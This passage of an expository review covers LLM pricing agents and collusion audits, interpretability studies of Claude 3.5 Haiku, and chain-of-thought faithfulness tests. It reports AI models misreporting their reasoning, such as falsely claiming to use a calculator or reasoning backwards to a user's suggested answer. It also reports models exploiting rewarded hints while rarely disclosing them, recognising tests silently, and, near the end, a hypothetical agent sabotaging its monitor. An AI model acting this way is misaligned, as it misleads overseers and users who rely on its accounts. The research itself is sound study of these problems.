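Prices may also stay high because the programs learned badly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, simulated two sellers of identical products, where customers will pay up to 2, the cost is 1, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The programs had no memory, so they could not collude. Those that experimented at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. Others started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn. They tried the price with the highest estimate, lowered that estimate when the price earned less than expected, and moved on to the next. These programs settled well above cost. A program of this kind can abandon a low price after a few bad rounds, when the rival happened to be cheaper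 still, and never return to it. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion, because the sellers keep prices high only by missing the opportunity to undercut each other.

A program may also misread demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product costs nothing to make and that each of two sellers has sales of

12 − 2 · (its own price) + (its rival's price)

The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. Suppose each seller learns only from its own prices and sales, and the two prices have always moved up and down together. Whenever a seller raised its price by 1, it lost two sales because of its own increase and gained one because of its rival's, for a net loss of one. Its records therefore fit the line sales = 12 − (its own price), and the best price on that line is 6. Both sellers end up at the monopoly price because each optimizes correctly but underestimates how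 many sales it loses by raising its own price. This is confounding, as in the shop whose high prices coincided with holidays.

The prices in the example move together from the start, but Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) proved in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this isn't necessary. Their sellers begin with independent random prices, then repeatedly fit a line and charge the best price on it. If their early prices are similar on average, and all above or all below the competitive price, the sellers later adjust in the same direction, which creates the correlation that misleads them and makes it persist. Simulations based on demand estimates for rented homes in Greater Boston also produced high rents.

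It is less clear how long such a mistake would last in practice. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show that sellers who ignore their rivals' prices still end up at the competitive price if they keep experimenting enough. If they cut back on experimenting too fast, they can end up at many different prices, some competitive and some not. A seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who does not, so sellers have a financial reason to correct the mistake. It seems most likely to last where rivals' prices are hard to observe.

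Some pricing programs set prices so high that even the sellers don't gain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested inexpensive models from four providers in a market with four competing sellers. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, yet a regulator who looked only at prices would have judged them the worst offenders.

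Studies of pricing software in real markets also usually cannot identify the mechanism that keeps prices high, as Calvano and colleagues note. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose by almost a third when nearby competitors all adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one did (recounted in Frick, 2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*). This suggests that the programs affect each other. They could be punishing each other's price cuts, but the result may also fit two programs that distort each other's estimates of demand.

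### Cutting a price in a copied market

In October 2026, Tran and Yu published an audit designed to tell these cases apart. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes and all future random numbers. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one round, then let both markets continue. Suppose both agents were charging 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1 per unit of the cut. The audit finds enforcement if the response is clearly larger than that of a firm maximising its current profit and the cut does not raise the profit of the agent that made it.

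The two markets share their random numbers, so any difference between them should come from the cut. This worked well for models on the researchers' own servers, where undisturbed copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. With OpenAI's models, undisturbed copies gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, which made the results noisier but did not bias them.

Tran and Yu used three other checks to avoid misreading the result. They ran the audit on agents that they knew would punish price cuts, such as the Q-learning programs, which responded to a cut by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much. They also ran it on agents that could not be colluding, such as a trader with no competitor. Finally, they changed the units. If every cost and price is ten times larger, a strategy that responds to the market will scale its prices to match, unlike a fixed rule.

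The last check revealed a problem with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. It charged 1.50, very near the competitive price, so it appeared to compete normally. In the market with tenfold prices, where the competitive markup is about 4.7, it still added half a unit to its cost. It had learned a fixed markup that happened to suit the original price scale, and it did not respond to its rival at all.

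Tran and Yu also trained one version of the model against tit-for-tat, a program that always copies the agent's last price, and another against a cheater, which undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all rounds. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost. The table shows what happened when they forced a 10% price cut in each pair.

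| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a multiple of the competitive level | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Rival's response per unit of the cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain or loss from the cut, in rounds of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The two pairs have practically identical prices and profits, but only the second pair would punish a price cut. The first agent learned not to undercut tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat never cuts first, the agent never learned how to respond to being undercut. When it is paired with a copy of itself, each copy acts as though the other would punish a cut, but neither would. The second agent learned to match the cheater's cuts because matching was profitable in the next round. When it is paired with a copy of itself, each copy would punish the other's cuts in the same way. The statistical method that Fish and colleagues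 used could not distinguish the two pairs because it relies on price changes, and the prices in both pairs stay constant.

Enforcement in this sense requires no intention. Training rewarded the second agent for making money against a cheater, and deterring its own copy is a side effect. Tran and Yu count any response that makes cheating unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Their audit therefore doesn't require anyone to identify the agent's goal, which observers of CoinRun failed to do, but a positive result isn't evidence of the agent's purpose either.

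The enforcement was also unreliable. It appeared in four of nine training runs that differed only in their random seeds, and in two others the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even when it appeared, it deterred only large cuts, because 2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price and a cut of up to 5% increased the cutter's profit even if the rival matched it.

Training would have rewarded a harsher response. If the agent started a price war, cutting its price far enough below both the cheater's price and the competitive one, the cheater stopped cheating for ten rounds. But in each run the agent tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though with thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced the language model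 to start a price war in one response out of ten, it learned the tactic, but in three of four runs it used it only in situations like those where they had forced it.

### Agents that wrote about price wars

Tran and Yu also audited nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about a third of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

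GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other agents did so in up to 16% of theirs and never retaliated. In a separate trading market where agents could exchange messages, 79% to 84% of one model's messages proposed acting together, but no agent threatened another or responded to a breach. A model's written reasoning can be wrong about what drives its behaviour, so an investigator who searched these notes for signs of a cartel would have found many and misjudged most of the agents.

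Tran and Yu's results undermine the case for inferring a cartel from a high price or a note expressing worry, but they do not overturn Fish and colleagues' main result. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 did retaliate. They also trained only small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and the true share of training runs that produce enforcement could be between 14% and 79%.

### How often learned punishments hold

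Frick asked the same question about a more modern kind of learning program in Calvano and colleagues' market. His programs use neural networks and can charge any price within a range. Experience with one price also changes their estimates for nearby prices, so they learn much faster than programs that update a table one cell at a time. They needed about 50,000 rounds, while Q-learning needs around a million. If prices change hourly, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

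In 100 simulations, profits rose on average 30% of the way to the monopoly level. Frick then forced each program in turn to make the most profitable one-round price cut. In 36% of these tests, keeping the high price would have been more profitable, because the rival punished the cut by lowering its own price and then gradually raising it again.

An unprofitable price cut is evidence of punishment only if the price was high and the rival visibly responded. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, but an agent gains nothing by changing a competitive price, whether or not its rival punishes it.

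Price cuts that were profitable typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent or less, averaged over 100 rounds. A program that learns by trial and error might never detect such a small gain, and prices could stay high for years without anyone enforcing them. Another learning method that Frick tried reached more than 80% of the available profit gain in around 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Its profits make it look far more collusive than his main programs, but any competitor could have exploited it.

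### When nobody agreed

To identify collusion, competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, while economists look for punishment, and either can exist without the other. Two managers who settle on a price have an agreement even if neither would retaliate when the other broke it. Tran and Yu's matching agents retaliate without any agreement. Calvano and colleagues conclude that this kind of collusion, which relies on punishment without an agreement, would defy current antitrust policy.

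The law could try to prohibit the punishment instead of the agreement, but ordinary competitors also match a rival's price cuts. In the audit, enforcement differed from normal competition in following a cut all the way rather than about a third of the way. A shopkeeper could hardly be expected to know which of the two a price reflects, and a rule that discouraged matching would protect high prices from the competition that lowers them.

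It matters a great deal whether the competitors share their software. If many landlords in a city let one supplier's program recommend their rents, each of them has a contract with that supplier, and investigators can ask what the landlords knew about each other's participation and whose data the program used. Defenders of such software, whose arguments Fisher (2025) summarises, say that it makes rents respond faster to the market and can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts even tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand. These arguments concern the software's effect on prices and do not settle whether the landlords agreed to use it together.

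Programs that learn separately leave no such contracts behind. Competitors who independently buy the same general-purpose model, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, are an intermediate case. Tran and Yu's enforcing pairs were also copies of one agent. Two firms could use the same model without knowing it, and each would have an innocent explanation for its choice.

When there is no agreement, investigators can only examine what each company chose and what it knew. If they look for an intention to collude, they may find only a wish for profit, as with Bathaee's trading system. But people wrote the prompt and decided what the agent could see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that these decisions can matter as much as the model. Agents that set a price every round using the full record of both firms' prices could keep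 prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that revised their pricing every 25 rounds using a summary of their own results moved towards competitive prices.

In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This standard is reasonable if it means knowing how the agent behaves, because a company can test that without access to a competitor's software. It can show its own agent a made-up price cut by the competitor and see what the agent does. Requiring the company to follow a language model's calculations could set an impossibly high standard.

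Part of the opacity of pricing software comes from legal caution rather than the software's complexity. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, since regulators could interpret the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

### Remedies that work in opposite directions

How to bring down a high price depends on why it is high. Programs can punish a price cut only if they can observe it, so hiding competitors' prices from them would remove the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues' programs priced competitively when they had no memory, because they couldn't punish earlier price cuts. But in Baek and colleagues' model, ignoring competitors' prices misled the sellers, and Wu and Zeevi found that markets became competitive when sellers took those prices into account. A regulator who mistook one case for the other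 could push prices higher.

Garra compared three interventions that do not depend on what the agents can see. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left many above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from an agent's profit, in proportion to how much it overcharged, brought prices close to that level even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Fixed fines might have done less, because they do not change the price a cartel settles on in the economic model Garra drew on. Adding a third seller that charged random prices was the most effective intervention, and it pushed the other sellers' prices below the competitive level for that market. Garra tested only one model, so the ranking is provisional, but it suggests that changing how much profit a high price earns works better than telling the agent how to behave.

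Someone still has to decide who should pay damages. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and took more of the profit. A court that held the firm leading prices upwards responsible would penalise a firm that had earned less from the high prices than the firms that followed it.

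## A language model whose account of its reasoning does not match its computation

Several of the pricing agents wrote about price wars but never retaliated against a price cut, so their notes were poor evidence of what drove their prices. Simple arithmetic is a clearer test of whether a language model can explain its own reasoning, because researchers have traced part of the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one.

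### Two paths to 95

The model worked out the size of the sum and its last digit separately. On one path, it added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and got a sum near 92. On the other, it added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and got a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and a short calculation explains why a network needs one. A single unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is above zero. Suppose a unit receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is meant to switch on whenever the two numbers add up to 5. It must then switch on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

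[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right is too, so the unit also wrongly switches on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which entries such as "6 and 9" provide.

The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The volumes count up from 1959, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

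Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mistaken account to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Training did not require its explanation to match its method. A much smaller model trained in the same way could give the same false account, so size alone does not explain the mismatch.

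### How the researchers traced the paths

This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it odd that the field's researchers know every weight in a network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any internal value, yet usually don't know how the network performs a task, just as Lucie didn't know how the system reached her credit score.

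Reading the individual neurons rarely helps, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

1. They train a *replacement model*. It substitutes new units, called features, for the original neurons. Training rewards it for reproducing the output of the neurons in each layer while keeping few features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token (a word or part of a word). Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
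2. They fit the replacement to a particular prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and add a correction wherever the features get a value wrong. The output then matches the original exactly.
3. They draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features affect each other and the answer. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight of the connection between them:

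   A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming links. A graph can have millions of links, so the researchers remove the weakest parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.
4. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

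The last step matters most, since the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about how the original works. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. The graph included Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model's output changed to Sacramento.

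They tested the addition paths in the same way. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. If the model had carried a 1 from the ones to the tens, the two paths should not have been so independent. The graph did not predict every detail. The answer of 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the feature for 9 would have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

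### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the gap comes from the replacement model. Its features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also built a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model and ran it without the corrections that make its outputs match the original's. They left out prompts that were easy for the original, and the replacement chose the same next token on only half of the rest. The corrections don't explain how the original produces its outputs. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words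 were corrections, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from, with the correct answer, 1945, as option B. The graph showed that the model had identified option B as correct, but not the computation that identified 1945 as the right year. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that groups at several organisations have replicated the original graphs.

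People can also misread the features. Ameisen and colleagues initially took the feature for "6 and 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", because the text examples they looked at fitted both descriptions. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature would be much harder to find.

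Despite these gaps, the researchers can recover particular causes. In one example, the model was given the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain below her ribs, and it suggested asking about vision problems. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder disorder. A doctor could use this method to learn which diagnosis led to the suggestion, without needing a full account of the network.

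### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered, so its description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer or action, is different because the model can use that text to work out the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if information from the prompt P reaches the answer A through the chain of thought C:

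P → C → A

When a language model's reasoning is unfaithful, the model takes a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses its chain of thought. The chain of thought may then look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it. One test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also require a faithful chain of thought to include all the factors that were critical to the answer. They don't expect it to describe every internal calculation, but they count it as unfaithful if it leaves out a correction the model made. In their example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the three sides using the correct value of 13, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

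Attribution graphs can show the difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues could see it calculating the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no calculation, though the method could have missed one. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, dividing by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model adjusted its reasoning to reach them. Changing the suggested answer did not affect the square root.

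### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can test for unfaithful reasoning without examining the network's internals. They add a cue to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether the cue appears in the model's stated reasoning. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position for new questions and generated explanations that supported the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

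Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a standard test for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The test works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

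The experiments used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time when it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A Claude model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also searched the reasoning for keywords and gave unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows the results of both methods for the five text hints.

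| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt contains the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

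The results for the professor hint differ so much partly because the second method accepted any matching keyword, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can write that a professor favours option C, then give an apparently independent argument for C. Whether this counts as disclosing the hint depends on what the reader needs to know.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader definition. The difference does not show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. The number of active parameters per token accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models, so on this evidence larger models are not much worse at disclosing what influenced them.

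Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found a reference to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt told the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the difference may not be the systematic suppression that Young infers.

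Hint tests may also exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, citing a warning by Zaman and Srivastava. The hint deliberately lets the model pick an answer without reasoning at all. On a hard problem with no hint, the model may need to write out its working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. On other tasks it can be "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that task difficulty influences how much the reasoning matters.

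A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model produced a long proof than of how it made a quick choice between options, and many decisions about people are quick choices. Researchers often overlook this limitation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on chains of thought as an account of how the model reached its output. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

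### People who misreport their own reasons

Psychologists had found the same pattern in people long before. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no. Turpin and colleagues got a similar result when they biased models towards choosing an option because of its position.

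Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and report a plausible cause instead. As evidence, they showed that observers who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same reasons as people who had been in it. On this theory, people's reports are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about carrying the 1 fits the theory well, because almost anyone would guess that somebody added 36 and 59 that way.

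The comparison is limited because Nisbett and Wilson studied reports that people gave after choosing, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. Researchers can also rerun a model without the hint, which makes a model's false account easier to expose than a shopper's.

The similarity also weakens Zerilli's defence of simple reasons. If people often misreport their reasons, a loan officer's explanation needs the same kind of check as a model's.

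### Many explanations for one small network

If a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, researchers might look for the true explanation in the network itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one such explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation.

Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has six hidden neurons, in two layers of three, and 18 weighted connections. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including:

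- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas always give the same output, but they compute it differently. Only a network that follows the first has to work out whether both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job alone, and then work out what its neurons compute. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if any value above 0.3 counts as "yes", but "A and B" if only values above 0.7 count. Both interpretations can work if other neurons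 supply the missing distinction. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that behave like its steps. If some neurons store "A and B" in the first formula, copying their values from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where only one input is 1 should change the output from 1 to 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas this way. Both passed every test, and they matched the network's internal values in a total of 159 different ways.

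Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of hidden neurons rose from four to ten, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

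This resembles the problem with rewards, where many goals fit the same behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues could see the whole network, whereas people who infer a goal from behaviour cannot see inside the agent. The ambiguity grew with the network's size, but complexity did not create it, since the XOR network is tiny.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The count of 85 circuits overstates the disagreement. A working circuit with one harmless connection added counts as another circuit, so many of the 85 probably overlap. Showing that a circuit can do the job alone also does not show that the network uses it, just as a hospital's backup generator can power the lights without powering them now. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. This objection has less force against the second strategy, which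 tests neurons inside the intact network and still allowed two formulas.

Another reply is that several descriptions can be true at once. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get identical predictions. Addition in language models is another example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some models represent numbers as positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks, and add by combining these positions. Ameisen and colleagues consider this complementary to their own account, because a number's last digit is its position on a clock with ten hours. Descriptions at different levels, in Marr's sense, can also both be true. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and for the same purpose. A neuron that computes "A or B" under one explanation computes "A and B" under another, and these are rival claims about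 what its values mean.

The most practical reply is that an explanation only needs to predict a system's behaviour and support interventions on it. Such an explanation is enough for many judgements. For example, whether Lucie would have got her loan with a higher income depends only on the network's inputs and outputs, so every correct description of what happens in between gives the same answer. But such an explanation may not be enough to remove an unwanted behaviour. If several circuits can produce the behaviour, disabling the one researchers found may leave the others working.

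Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation's steps to match a network's internal values, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. They argue that the ideal explanation of this kind is unique. Their standard would rule out many of the rival explanations, but the more internal values an explanation has to match, the closer it comes to the full calculation that was useless to Lucie. They recognise that the field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases.

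### Translating internal values into words

Attribution graphs require a person to spend considerable time on each prompt. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a faster method for large models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a model. One turns the list of internal values at a point in the text, h, into a description in ordinary language, z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the values:

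h → z → ĥ

In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, training rewards the pair for making ĥ as similar to h as possible, and the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. On the largest models, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal values, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model recognised tests as tests without saying so. However, the descriptions include false claims about the text the model has read, and further training does not make these less frequent.

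A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because one copy only has to write text that the other can decode. Before the main training, the developers train both copies on descriptions written by Claude. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced these with implausible descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The resulting system reconstructed the internal values nearly as well as the normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This ambiguity resembles the one that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks, though it occurs in a working language model and concerns a different method.

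Even a true description may not identify a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help to predict behaviour. They built an automated system that searches for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to find the cause. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error because they did not describe what the function did.

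The researchers then gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use natural language autoencoders or one of two other tools that read internal values. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model tested. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together, as people do with any correlational model.

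Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, so this result does not cover them. They also barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the internal values, because it could otherwise have found the answer by experiment. The same tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. An explanation of a naturally occurring behaviour may be harder to find.

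A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars. It found causes by editing prompts, so no one had to interpret the network. The method can find only causes that the investigating system tests, and it does not show how the model processes them.

According to an Anthropic paper from July 2026, which RSS Parrot summarises, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, the two paths to 95 may belong to the automatic part. But a model can learn about its own behaviour without observing its own computation, so researchers may also be able to train models to give better accounts of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used experimental results to train models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models also became much better at judging whether removing a hint would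 change their answer, although their training had not included that kind of test.

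## Language-model agents and the question of motive

A language model can give a wrong account of its own reasoning even when it has only added two numbers. Such mistakes matter more when the model does something troubling while working as an agent that edits files, sends messages or runs code. The AI safety researchers Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be trying to escape supervision, or it may have misunderstood the code. The same bug would need a different remedy in each case. A simple text filter might stop a confused agent from repeating the mistake, but, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, a model that meant to subvert its monitor would get round the filter, and the developer would need more expensive safeguards.

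### A counterfactual definition of intention

Investigators need a way to distinguish what an agent intended from a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a counterfactual test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined this test for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their version, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

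In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000.

| What happens whether or not Bob starts the fire | Bob's gain if he starts it | Bob's gain if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | £6,000 | £0 |
| He gets the insurance money | £6,000 | £10,000 |
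| Alice's car is destroyed | £6,000 | £0 |

If the money were coming anyway, Bob would keep his garage, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were doomed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew he would. (The law sometimes counts near-certain side effects as intended too.) With a for the action, a′ for an alternative, o for the outcome and U for the agent's payoff, the central condition is:

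E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, do(O = o)]

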